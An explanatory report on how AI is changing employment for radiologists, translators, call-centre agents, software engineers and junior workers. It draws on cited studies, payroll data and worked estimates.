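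| Cut in radiologists' hours per scan | Growth in scans needed to offset it | Total hours after 41 per cent growth |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 16% | up 21% |
| 33% | 49% | down 6% |
| 49% | 96% | down 28% |

At the middle estimate, past growth would not quite offset the saving. Hospitals have so many empty posts that they could probably absorb a 6 per cent drop without dismissing anyone, but a 28 per cent drop would be much harder to absorb.

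The argument that radiologists' other tasks protect their jobs now looks weaker. Mousa relies on a 2012 study in which radiologists at three hospitals spent only 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. Langlotz and colleagues, reviewing more research, found that radiologists spent 66.7 per cent of their time performing and interpreting imaging studies and 0.2 per cent talking to patients. If a machine took over a task that fills a share s of the working day, each radiologist could handle 1/(1 − s) times as many scans, provided the other tasks grew in proportion to the number of scans. That is about 1.6 times as many at 36 per cent and 3 times as many at 66.7 per cent. The higher figure includes some procedures radiologists do by hand, so the true potential lies between the two.

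Regulation prevents some uses of AI. The FDA makes it fairly easy to sell software that assists a doctor, but a developer whose software works without one must also show that it will reject any scan it can't read reliably. One of the few products to pass, IDx-DR, checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. It may be used only on adults who haven't already been diagnosed with such damage, and it must reject blurred pictures.

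Liability is another obstacle. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of American malpractice payouts, and insurers fear that one software fault could harm thousands of patients. Many policies now cover only readings that a licensed doctor has reviewed. The maker of IDx-DR avoided this problem by accepting liability itself, which is easier for a narrow product than for one that reads every abdominal scan.

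Payment rules may matter most. Medicare and Medicaid, the public scheme for people on low incomes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. A hospital that let software work alone would lose that income. Payment also affects which assistive tools spread, as it did with mammograms. Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026) describes the same pattern today and finds that hospitals are buying AI to read more scans, not to replace radiologists.

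These rules guarantee that a radiologist signs each report, but not that hospitals need as many radiologists. If checking a machine's draft took a quarter as long as writing a report, hospitals could follow the same rules with far fewer radiologists. According to Boles Blogs, a Swedish breast-screening trial of more than 100,000 women compared the usual reading by two radiologists with reading by one radiologist and AI. AI cut the reading work by 44 per cent, and 12 per cent fewer cancers appeared between screenings. American clinics usually have one radiologist read a mammogram, so they have no second reading to cut. To reduce the work as much, they would have to leave some scans unread by any doctor. Langlotz and colleagues cite studies suggesting that AI could safely clear up to half of screening mammograms this way.

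Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, would like to go further. *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, an AuntMinnie opinion piece that argues against the idea, quotes him as saying that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". The rules may be the main barrier for routine mammograms, but the models' errors on CT scans would be a reason to keep a doctor even without the rules.

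Wu (2026) points out in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that keeping a doctor also requires doctors who can tell when the machine is wrong. Xiao Wenbo, head of radiology at the Hangzhou hospital, found that junior doctors wrote reports close to a senior doctor's standard with DAMO RADAR, but went back to a junior standard without it. Xiao wants them to read each scan alone before they see the machine's answer. Experienced doctors may also lose ability. The Decoder describes a Polish study of doctors who regularly used AI in bowel examinations. Without it, their detection rate for precancerous growths was 22.4 per cent, down from 28.4 per cent.

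### Translators

Translators faced competition from AI earlier. Google Translate became a phone app in 2010. According to Understanding AI's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI*, Google first used the transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, for machine translation in 2017. Today's systems translate everyday text between major languages fluently, but they still make mistakes that a reader who knows only one of the languages cannot spot. Much commercial work is post-editing, in which a translator corrects a machine's first draft. Translators keep more of the work on texts where errors are expensive or style matters, such as contracts and novels.

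Pedro Llanos-Paredes and Carl Benedikt Frey, of the University of Oxford, compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010 and found that translator employment did worse where people used Google Translate more. The result held when they used an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects how much people use the app but should have no other effect on translators' jobs. They did this to address the possibility that people turn to the app where translators are already scarce. They also report in VoxEU's *Lost in translation* (2025) that demand for foreign-language skills fell in other occupations, so part of the loss affected people who are not counted as translators, such as bilingual sales staff.

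At first machine translation only slowed the growth in translators' jobs. The Financial Times's *How AI has de-skilled translation* finds that the number of American translators has fallen markedly over the past five years, and that their share of all employment is almost 20 per cent below its peak. Their typical pay is now consistently lower than in the economy as a whole. These national trends are consistent with the comparison between local markets, but they are weaker evidence that machine translation is the cause.

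That headline's suggestion that translation has been losing skill is less certain. In Autor and Thompson's model, deskilling lowers pay but increases the number of workers. Both translators' pay and their numbers have fallen, which looks more like a fall in demand. Post-editors still have to know both languages. Some clients may pay less because correcting a draft takes fewer hours, or because they underestimate how hard it is.

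Demand for translators fell while people were translating far more. For example, research on eBay by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson found that automatic translation of listings raised international exports by 17.5 per cent, as Fortune (2026) reports. Cheaper translation created a good deal of new trade without any translator working on those listings, just as callers could dial without a local operator.

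### Call-centre agents

Companies use AI in customer service either to help agents or to answer customers directly. The best-known study, by Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, is about AI that helps agents. They followed more than 5,000 support agents at a software company that was introducing an AI assistant, which read customers' messages and suggested replies. The company gave agents the assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who didn't have it yet.

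The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) describes a study in which call-centre agents with an AI assistant resolved about 15 per cent more issues an hour, and the less experienced gained most. A newcomer with good suggestions can manage without some of what a veteran has learned, which makes novices more attractive to hire but reduces the advantage of experience. The study measured productivity rather than employment. At that rate, a company with the same number of issues would need about 13 per cent fewer hours of agents' work.

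AI that answers customers directly could remove many more jobs. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that customer support would be "totally gone" (Sellers, 2026, *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*). *Where will call center workers go*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that jobs will disappear because a person costs $2 to $10 a call, AI will cost pennies, and the number of calls is more or less fixed. The fixed number of calls is a plausible assumption, since few people want to call their bank more often, but better service might lead customers to ask about things they now put up with.

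Value the Markets' *AI shakes up the call center industry* reports that the Swedish payments company Klarna replaced a 700-person customer service department with AI in 2023 and saved money, with mixed results. AI now handles many routine enquiries, which leaves call-centre agents with harder ones and may mean they need more training.

The latest employment figures show a decline, though a far smaller one than Altman forecast. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, and in no other quarter since 2009. The fall began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs used to grow in line with other office work, but after ChatGPT appeared they stalled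 or declined while other office work kept growing. This makes a general slump an unlikely cause, but does not rule out others, such as better self-service websites.

The number of customer service representatives in the United States fell 3.7 per cent, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000 at the latest count, according to Contact Center Pipeline (2026). Between 30 and 45 per cent of American contact-centre workers leave each year, so employers could have made that cut by not replacing one or two months' leavers. A cut made this way would first affect people trying to enter the occupation. Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* finds that customer service job advertisements are about 10 per cent below their pre-pandemic level, while advertisements in general are above theirs, and that pay growth has stalled since May 2025.

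Call-centre agents who change occupation seldom move into better-paid work. Revelio Labs finds that 10.8 per cent of those who did so in middle-income countries went into technical support, software and similar work, where median pay was 7 to 13 per cent higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

In the Philippines, one of the main countries to which foreign companies send this work, contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a rise of 3.7 per cent to 1.68 million, according to industry association figures reported by The Straits Times. This seems to contradict the figures above, but business process firms also do back-office work such as handling records, so the total can grow even if telephone work does not. AI may also be moving jobs to the Philippines from richer countries such as the United States.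 Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that AI makes it easier to trade labour between countries by reducing language barriers.

Filipino employers have lowered their expectations, though not necessarily because of AI. The wider outsourcing industry once aimed for 2.5 million workers by 2028, which would now take growth of 9.6 per cent a year. Its best case is now 2.14 million, which would take about 4 per cent a year. American politicians are trying to discourage companies from sending calls abroad, which alone could make clients hesitate.

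### Explaining the difference

Employers cannot find enough radiologists even at over half a million dollars a year, while the job markets for American translators and customer service agents have weakened. There is also good evidence that these jobs differ in what machines do alone. A translated eBay listing or a chatbot's answer can reach the customer without any human work, so extra demand for it creates no jobs for translators or agents. A scan in the United States nearly always needs a radiologist, so extra scans add to radiologists' work even when AI makes each one quicker.

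Licensing and liability may be what keep the radiologist in place, but this is more conjectural. No comparable rule stops a company from publishing a machine translation or letting a chatbot handle a complaint, which fits this explanation. But radiology also has an ageing population to serve, a limited supply of trained doctors and models that still make mistakes with high confidence. Three occupations with so many differences are too few to show how much each difference contributed. Comparing hospitals under different rules would help, especially if a large insurer began paying for scans that no doctor had read.

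The claim that call centres are shrinking because customers already make all the calls they want is also conjecture, since the employment figures do not show how the number of calls changes with price.

Long training does not by itself protect a worker's job. A comparison of only radiologists and call-centre agents would suggest that it does, because radiology takes many years to learn and call-centre work does not. But translators also need years to master a language, and their employment has fallen. Their knowledge remained hard to acquire, but many customers no longer needed a person who had it.

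## Software engineers and coding agents

No law requires a licensed engineer to approve a program before a company sells it, so software developers lack the protection that American radiologists have. Most software companies still have a second developer read each change before it goes into the product. So far this review has limited how much AI raises output, even at firms where AI writes much of the code.

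### Compilers and the growth of programming

Programmers in the late 1940s wrote instructions as numbers, each of which made the machine do one small thing, such as adding two stored values. In the 1950s they began using compilers, programs that translate notation closer to ordinary algebra into those instructions. Fortran, which John Backus's team at IBM released in 1957, cut the number of statements a programmer had to write by about 95 per cent.

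The number of programmers still grew. The 1970 census counted roughly 160,000 in the United States, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' household survey counted 443,000 in 1983 and 613,000 in 1998. From 1983 to 1998, the number of systems analysts and computer scientists, who mostly work out what a system should do, rose from 276,000 to 1.47 million. As with bookkeepers and accountants, the job closest to the automated task grew more slowly than a related job.

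Compilers were only one cause of this growth. Computers also became far cheaper over the same decades, so people found many more things to program. Compilers did make it easier to become a programmer, since a scientist who would never have learned machine instructions could learn Fortran in a few weeks. Some of the new programmers therefore needed less expertise than the old ones, at least about the machine itself.

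### A share of the code and a share of the work

A coding agent is a program built on a language model that can read a company's files, write code, run it and correct its own mistakes over many steps. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, described its use of agents in October 2026, in the document it filed before selling shares to the public. Claude now writes 90 per cent of the code, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) dates the figure to September and adds that productivity rose 45-fold. However, the 45-fold figure compares the amount of code contributed per engineer with 2024, which is not the same as measuring productivity.

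Anthropic's own staff gave a more modest estimate a few months earlier. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but 130 research staff polled about their own output gave a median estimate of about four times as much. Claude's share of the code also depends on what is counted. The same article puts it at over 80 per cent of the code going into Anthropic's products in May, while the company's leaders estimated over 90 per cent when they included scripts and experiments, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

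Agents can write a large share of the code while replacing a small share of the work. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day, and now writes 50 while an agent writes 450. The agent writes 90 per cent of the code, but the engineer's typing has only halved, and most of the agent's lines are ones that nobody would have written before. Typing is also a small part of the job. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts writing and testing code at roughly 25 to 35 per cent of software work, with the rest going to tasks such as review, debugging, meetings and finding out what the customer needs. An agent that did all the writing and testing would still leave about two-thirds of the old job. Programmers likewise still had plenty to do when Fortran's compiler generated every instruction that the machine ran.

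Finished tasks are a better measure than lines of code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success varied with the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents managed 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of the tasks that involved writing code for running finished models. Researchers presumably hand over tasks that they expect an agent to manage, so the success rate across all their work is probably lower. Agents can also be expensive. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users ran up bills of $23,000 a day.

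### What happened at 718 firms

Anthropic and OpenAI sell these tools and have unusually skilled staff, so neither is a good guide to how much the tools help an ordinary software team. The best evidence on ordinary firms comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which uses records from Jellyfish, a company whose software lets managers track their engineering teams' work. The August version covers about 300 million work events, such as code changes, finished tasks and calendar meetings, at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026.

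Firms adopted AI at different times, partly because legal approval, security checks and trials took much longer at some firms than at others. Chen and Stratton could therefore compare firms that had adopted a tool with firms that had not, as Feigenbaum and Gross did with cities and dial telephones. The comparison could mislead if the firms that hurried to buy new tools were growing faster anyway.

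Chen and Stratton studied AI assistants and agents separately. Assistants suggest code while a person types or answer questions in a chat, and agents carry out longer tasks with less supervision. A "pull request" is a set of changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check. They measured finished work by counting the tasks that teams marked as complete in Jira, a project-tracking program. Teams normally do this once the code is in use.

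Chen and Stratton revised the study on 14 November to cover 655 firms, with data up to August 2026. The last column shows the new figures, as reported by Woodruff (2026) in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

| Change after adoption | Assistants (August version) | Agents (August version) | Agents (November version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | up 12%, uncertain | up 30% | up 44% |
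| Pull requests | up 5%, uncertain | up 23% | up 35.7% |
| Finished tasks | no clear change | no clear change, 12% at most | up 13.7%, borderline |

In both versions, agents raised the amount of code far more than the amount of finished work. A simple count of finished tasks would miss any growth in their size, so in August Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long each task would take an engineer. They found no sign that tasks had grown.

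The effect on an individual who uses an agent is probably larger than these figures, because they average over everyone at the firm, including people who never opened the tool. But the firm-wide average is what matters for employment.

Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment in the August data. They measured a firm's total staff by the number of people who listed it as their employer on LinkedIn, and for agents they could rule out a fall of more than 2.9 per cent. They measured the number of engineers by active users on Jellyfish, and there they could rule out only a fall of more than 13.8 per cent.

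This is enough to reject the simplest forecast of job losses, which assumes that firms want only as many pull requests as before. In that case, a 23 per cent rise per engineer would have let them cut engineering staff by about 19 per cent. But a loss of one engineer in ten would still fit the data, and most people would call that a large effect. The tighter limit on total staff adds little, because where engineers make up a fifth of a company, losing 13.8 per cent of them reduces total staff by only 2.8 per cent.

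The method would also miss any effect that reached all firms at once. If managers everywhere stopped hiring because they expected agents to improve, firms with and without agents would shrink together, and the comparison would show no effect. It would also leave out jobs lost at companies outside the sample that could not compete with the firms using agents.

### The queue for review

Chen and Stratton attribute the missing output to code review. When a developer submits a pull request, a colleague reads it, asks for corrections and eventually approves it. Suppose a team submits 100 pull requests a week and its reviewers have time for 105. If agents raise submissions to 123, the backlog grows by 18 a week, and after ten weeks 180 changes are waiting for review and customers can't use them yet.

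Problems in the code lengthen the review queue. After firms adopted agents, a larger share of changes needed revision and reviewers wrote more comments. In the November figures that Woodruff reports, the time from submission to approval rose by 56.1 per cent. Changes waited 59.9 per cent longer for a reviewer to pick them up, and the review itself took 58.5 per cent longer.

Firms responded by shifting engineers towards review, and most engineers kept their jobs. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7 per cent and labour spent on review rose by 43.4 per cent. If these were the engineers' only two activities and their total hours stayed the same, review would have risen from about a third of their time to about half.

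Hiring more reviewers is difficult. In 82.8 per cent of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code, whereas a colleague chosen at random would have known it only 17.2 per cent of the time. A newcomer may be an excellent programmer and still need months to learn how one company's system fits together, and diplomas and job titles don't show who has that knowledge.

Woodruff, a software developer, had written two days earlier that most teams cope with the large volume of code by approving it without much reading. Woodruff withdrew the claim after seeing the study, which found that reviews had become slower and more thorough and that bug reports per developer had not clearly changed. Woodruff cautions that companies that pay for a service like Jellyfish are probably more disciplined than most, and that bug reports do not measure serious failures.

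Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, studied 669 developers working on 103 software projects and found that their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after agents arrived. But the same happened in projects without agents, so agents were probably not the cause. The developers also wrote longer descriptions of their changes and tested somewhat more, which might make a reviewer's job easier. It is unclear why reviews got faster in these projects and slower at the Jellyfish firms.

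People at Anthropic describe the same bottleneck task in their own work. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* quotes a June 2026 talk by Fiona Fung, who directs engineering for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Fung said that writing code and tests rarely slowed the team any more, but checking the results, reviewing code and keeping it secure did. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their week to read everything their agents produced, and many instead built tools to monitor the agents. Hiring managers there also began to give more weight to judgement and autonomy, and less to knowledge of a technical field.

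### Agents after March 2026

The August study may understate what agents can do now, because its data stop in March 2026, when agents were spreading and improving quickly. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that the number of people using Codex, OpenAI's agent, grew more than fivefold in the first half of the year. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold. OpenAI's own success rate on research tasks doubled between March and October. A firm that adopted agents in January 2026 would have contributed at most three months of data, from a period when the agents were weaker and its staff were still learning to use them.

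The November revision supports this suspicion. It adds five months of data, and its best estimate is that finished tasks rose 13.7 per cent, slightly above the August version's upper limit of 12 per cent. The set of firms also changed between versions, so better agents may not explain the whole difference. In the November figures, finished tasks still rose less than a third as much as lines of code.

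A second large study found an even bigger gap between code written and software released. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026. 虎嗅网's *MIT与沃顿研究：AI编码智能体显著提升代码量但发布版本仅增20%* (2026) reports that, with agents that work alongside a developer, lines of code rose by 741 per cent, pull requests by 65 per cent and releases of finished software by 20 per cent. The 741 per cent figure applies to individuals who took up the tools, and some of them may have done so just as they began a big project.

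Demirer and colleagues also estimate how easily extra code can replace human work at later stages, such as review and distribution. Their elasticity of substitution is 0.25, which means extra code can barely make up for a shortage of that work. If code and human work counted equally at the start, doubling the code without adding human work would raise output by about 21 per cent, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26 per cent.

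### Developer jobs and vacancies

Official counts do not yet show a collapse in software jobs, but the available ones date from 2024, before Claude Code and Codex went on sale. That year the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.7 million software developers, who design programs as well as write them, and 121,000 computer programmers, who mainly turn other people's designs into code. From that base, it expected employment of developers and software testers to grow by 15 per cent over the following decade and employment of programmers to fall by 6 per cent. The number of programmers is small partly because the bureau now counts as developers many people it would once have called programmers.

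Vacancies have been much weaker than employment. By early 2022, an index of American software vacancies from the job site Indeed had more than doubled from its pre-pandemic level, but by the middle of 2025 it was about a third below its pre-pandemic level. Most of this fall came before companies could buy coding agents. Rising interest rates and the end of a hiring boom are more likely causes, and a chart that begins in 2022 would make AI look responsible for far more of the decline than it was.

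*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) offers newer evidence from 34.8 million job advertisements by public companies in the United States. Tsyvinski treats a company as more exposed to agents if its share price tends to move with the total amount of work that people give to AI agents each week. At companies one standard deviation more exposed than average, growth in job advertisements was 2.11 per cent lower over the next six months and 3.20 per cent lower over nine months. After the release of Claude Code 2.0, a much more capable agent, the six-month difference was 4.73 per cent. Once Tsyvinski accounted for agents, general AI use had no such relation to hiring.

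These advertisements cover all occupations, so they do not show how many developers firms wanted. The share-price measure could also pick up companies that are losing customers to AI. Those companies would cut hiring even if agents had not taken over any of their employees' tasks. The decline was concentrated in jobs below senior level, which matters for people starting out in software and other exposed occupations.

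A firm can stop hiring without dismissing anyone, so the total number of employed developers could stay steady for some time while firms advertise fewer jobs. Chen and Stratton's employment figures would be slow to show the drop in hiring, especially since most firms had used agents for only a few months.

### More software, or automatic review?

People who expect the occupation to keep growing argue that demand for software is far from satisfied. The occupation grew after compilers came into use, and most organisations can name a program they want but can't afford. Wages make up much of the cost of software, so higher productivity should lower its price more than a faster drill lowered the price of a railway. If demand is elastic, cheaper software would mean more work for developers.

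Demirer and colleagues' findings on app stores give some reason for doubt. After mid-2025, the number of new apps grew faster in the Apple and Chrome stores and somewhat faster in Google's, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in the four stores they examined. Most of the additional apps had almost no users. This resembles the late stage of the cotton industry, when customers already had as much as they could use, though here the limit may be people's attention or their ability to find new apps. These findings are weak evidence about software that companies write for themselves, where a program with twenty users can be worth a lot.

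Extra demand for software may also bypass developers. Johnston and colleagues found that the number of Codex users grew fastest outside software development. An accountant who has an agent build a small program to sort invoices gets new software without giving a developer any work. Nobody counts these programs, so it is hard to know how many of them developers would otherwise have written. The number is probably small, since most of the programs would have been too minor to justify paying a developer.

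The more pessimistic argument is that AI will take over review as well. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* reports that an agent already takes part in more than one in five reviews on GitHub, the main site where developers store and share code, and that use of GitHub's own AI reviewer grew tenfold in under a year. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that Demirer and colleagues expect AI to ease the later bottlenecks as it improves. But in Chen and Stratton's November data, people still did most of the reviewing, although 79.1 per cent of firms had adopted AI review tools.

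In Chen and Stratton's simulation, software output rises by 57.8 per cent by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its present speed. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341.4 per cent. If the same number of engineers produced all that software, customers would have to want about 4.4 times as much of it for everyone to stay employed, compared with about 1.6 times in the slower case. The two arguments are therefore compatible. While people review the code, the review queue limits how many of them a firm can do without, and demand matters less. Once machines do the reviewing, developers' jobs depend much more on how much additional software people want and on whether making it still takes any human work.

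Managers have a strong incentive to find out. Woodruff worries that they will make review look faster by approving more changes automatically or letting one model approve another's work, and that the loss of understanding will show only months later. There may be fewer good reviewers in any case, because developers have usually learned a system by writing parts of it, and they now spend less time doing so.

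## Junior and senior hiring in occupations exposed to AI

Firms can cut hiring without dismissing anyone, so a fall in demand for beginners may barely show in total employment. Researchers therefore have to look at young workers separately. American payroll records show young workers falling behind in the occupations where AI can do the most, but it is harder to establish how much of this is due to AI.

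### Young workers in the payroll records

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Their sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. They divided occupations into five groups by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI could do. The estimate is based on ratings by GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, of how easily language models could automate each task in official job descriptions. Software developers and customer service representatives are in the most exposed group.

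The table shows how employment in the sample changed between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026.

| Workers | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| All ages, all occupations | up 6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | up 4% |
| Ages 22–25, all occupations | down 2% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | down 11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | up 10% |
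| Ages 35–49, two most exposed fifths | up 10% |

If young workers in exposed occupations had kept pace with other young workers, 100 of them would have become 110. Instead there were 89, and

89 / 110 ≈ 0.81,

so their employment is 19 per cent lower than it would have been. People sometimes misread this as a 19 per cent fall in jobs, but about half of the gap comes from growth in the other occupations. By the same measure, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

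Employment trends also differ by age within single occupations. Monthly figures from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab show that employment has fallen sharply among developers aged 22 to 25, fallen modestly among those slightly older, and grown among the rest. The pattern is similar for customer service representatives. Age makes little difference among stock clerks, whose work is less exposed to AI, and the youngest home health aides have gained more jobs than older ones. If companies simply wanted less software, older developers would probably have lost jobs too, though hiring freezes in a slump also hurt beginners most.

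Reduced hiring accounts for the gap. Since 2022 young workers have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and the decline has been at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. People who already have jobs have therefore fared much better than the telephone operators whose exchanges switched to dialling. Exposure to AI has hardly affected salaries either, though the records leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations.

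### Uses of AI that replace or help workers

People in the same occupation can use AI in different ways. One developer might give the model a whole task, while another discusses a design with it and then writes the code. Anthropic publishes estimates of how often people use Claude in each way for each occupation's tasks, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared these estimates with the payroll records.

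Employment of young workers has grown less in occupations where people hand over more of their work to AI. In occupations where the share of AI use that hands over work was one standard deviation higher, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew by about 10 percentage points less. The difference shrank with age and was close to zero for workers over 40. In occupations where people mostly use AI as a helper, employment of young workers shows no clear pattern, but employment of workers aged 41 to 49 grew by about 2 percentage points more.

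One possible reason is that beginners and language models know similar things, because both have learned mainly from written material. Experienced workers also know things that nobody has written down, such as which customers exaggerate their problems. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that depend on formal knowledge, and employment of experienced workers grew faster in those that depend on practice. But the result for young workers is no longer clear after adjusting for how many people in each occupation have degrees.

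### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet have proposed rising interest rates as another explanation. American rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction jobs, tend to have low AI exposure. Adjusting for this sensitivity changes the difference between the most and least exposed fifths only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. However, their measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020, which mostly affected industries that make goods, so it could miss much of the effect of higher rates on software companies and other office employers in 2022.

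Over-hiring during the pandemic is a more serious rival explanation. Exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020, when people could do much of this work from home. By the middle of that year, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations had risen by about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth. On the same measure, it has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom and returned the two groups to roughly their 2018 and 2019 positions by November 2022. The other 17 points came later, when a simple correction should have been over. The gap also remains when the researchers leave out technology firms, where over-hiring was notorious.

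This is a good reply to the claim that the whole gap is a correction, but AI may not have caused all of the decline after November 2022. Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that, with the fullest set of adjustments, the decline becomes statistically clear only in 2024, and that other causes probably explain the earlier part. There is also reason for caution in the figures for young women, whose jobs fell in number over the past year by 5.4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 3.6 per cent in the least exposed fifth.

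Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation changes the result most, cutting the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 18 points to 9. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared, which would make the smaller figure more accurate. But AI may be replacing what graduates learned at university, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The payroll records are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

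Remote work could also hurt beginners, who learn partly by sitting near experienced colleagues. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the link between AI and junior hiring becomes much weaker once they account for remote work. In the payroll data, a similar adjustment reduces the gap only from 18 points to 15. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements rather than payroll records, which may explain the disagreement.

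The gap is also much smaller in the national American Community Survey. From 2022 to 2024, young workers in the most exposed fifth fell only 2 points behind those in the least exposed, compared with 13 points at ADP's clients. The gaps in the two sources are similar for professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. The sources differ on education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. The 19 per cent figure is therefore more convincing for private office work than for the whole economy.

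### Why national totals may show nothing

Other studies have found little or no effect on employment, including Humlum and Vestergaard's 2025 study of Denmark, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a Danish and an American study that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, and nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three years.

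These findings are compatible with a large effect on beginners. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 per cent of the jobs in the payroll sample in November 2022, and about 57 per cent of them were in the two most exposed fifths. Their shortfall of 21 jobs for every 100 they started with is therefore

0.074 × 0.57 × 0.21 ≈ 0.009,

or about 0.9 per cent of all jobs in the sample, spread over three and a half years. A study of total employment could easily miss it, and so could an executive who was asked about the firm as a whole.

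Newer Danish data show that a national average can hide changes at particular firms. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, followed firms that first used AI in 2023 and compared each firm's employment with its earlier trend. Relative to firms without AI, the adopters were 6 per cent below their earlier trend after two years and 11 per cent below it by late 2025. The whole shortfall came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which reduced hiring instead of dismissing people. Those firms employ too few people to affect the national total. Exposed industries as a whole lost jobs, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of that loss to firms adopting AI.

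German evidence is mixed. The ifo Institute's *AI and the Labor Market* (2026) reports falling employment among people starting their careers in exposed occupations, while total employment is stable. But *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) cites another German study that found no statistically clear effect on workers in their twenties after accounting for remote work and the recession. It also cites a study of job advertisements in 110 economies, which found that demand fell in exposed occupations, but not clearly more for juniors than for seniors.

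### What happened at firms that adopted AI

Comparing firms avoids some of the problems of comparing occupations. According to AI World, Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum tracked 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms and found that firms using AI sharply slowed junior hiring from early 2023, while their senior employment kept growing. But early 2023 was only a few months after ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have reorganised their work around it. Firms also choose whether to adopt AI, and adopters may already have been planning staffing changes for other reasons.

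Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied 5,414 multinational firms that already stored their code on GitHub and could buy its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, from January 2023. The lawyers, security staff and buyers who had to approve new software already met whenever a firm's GitHub contract came up for review. The firms had set their review dates before Copilot existed, so an early review made a firm more likely to adopt Copilot early for reasons unrelated to its hiring plans.

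A year after its review, a firm was 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than a firm still waiting for its review, and it hired 7.6 per cent fewer technical workers a month. Since the review changed only about one firm in five's decision about Copilot, the effect on those firms must have been several times larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate that they hired 29 per cent fewer technical workers, or about 39 a quarter instead of 55.

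The estimate is right only if contract reviews affected hiring only through Copilot. Two checks support this assumption. Reviews had no effect on technical hiring before Copilot went on sale, and they had no effect afterwards on the hiring of accountants and other non-technical professionals. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

When firms adopted Copilot, they cut hiring almost entirely among beginners for coding-heavy jobs. Hiring of junior software engineers dropped by about 40 per cent, while hiring of experienced ones did not change. Before Copilot, 72 per cent of junior technical recruits went into coding-heavy jobs, and Raymond and Dillon estimate that adoption reduced this to 52 per cent. Firms also became choosier about experienced engineers. Those they hired had about 1.3 more years of potential experience and were more likely to hold an advanced degree.

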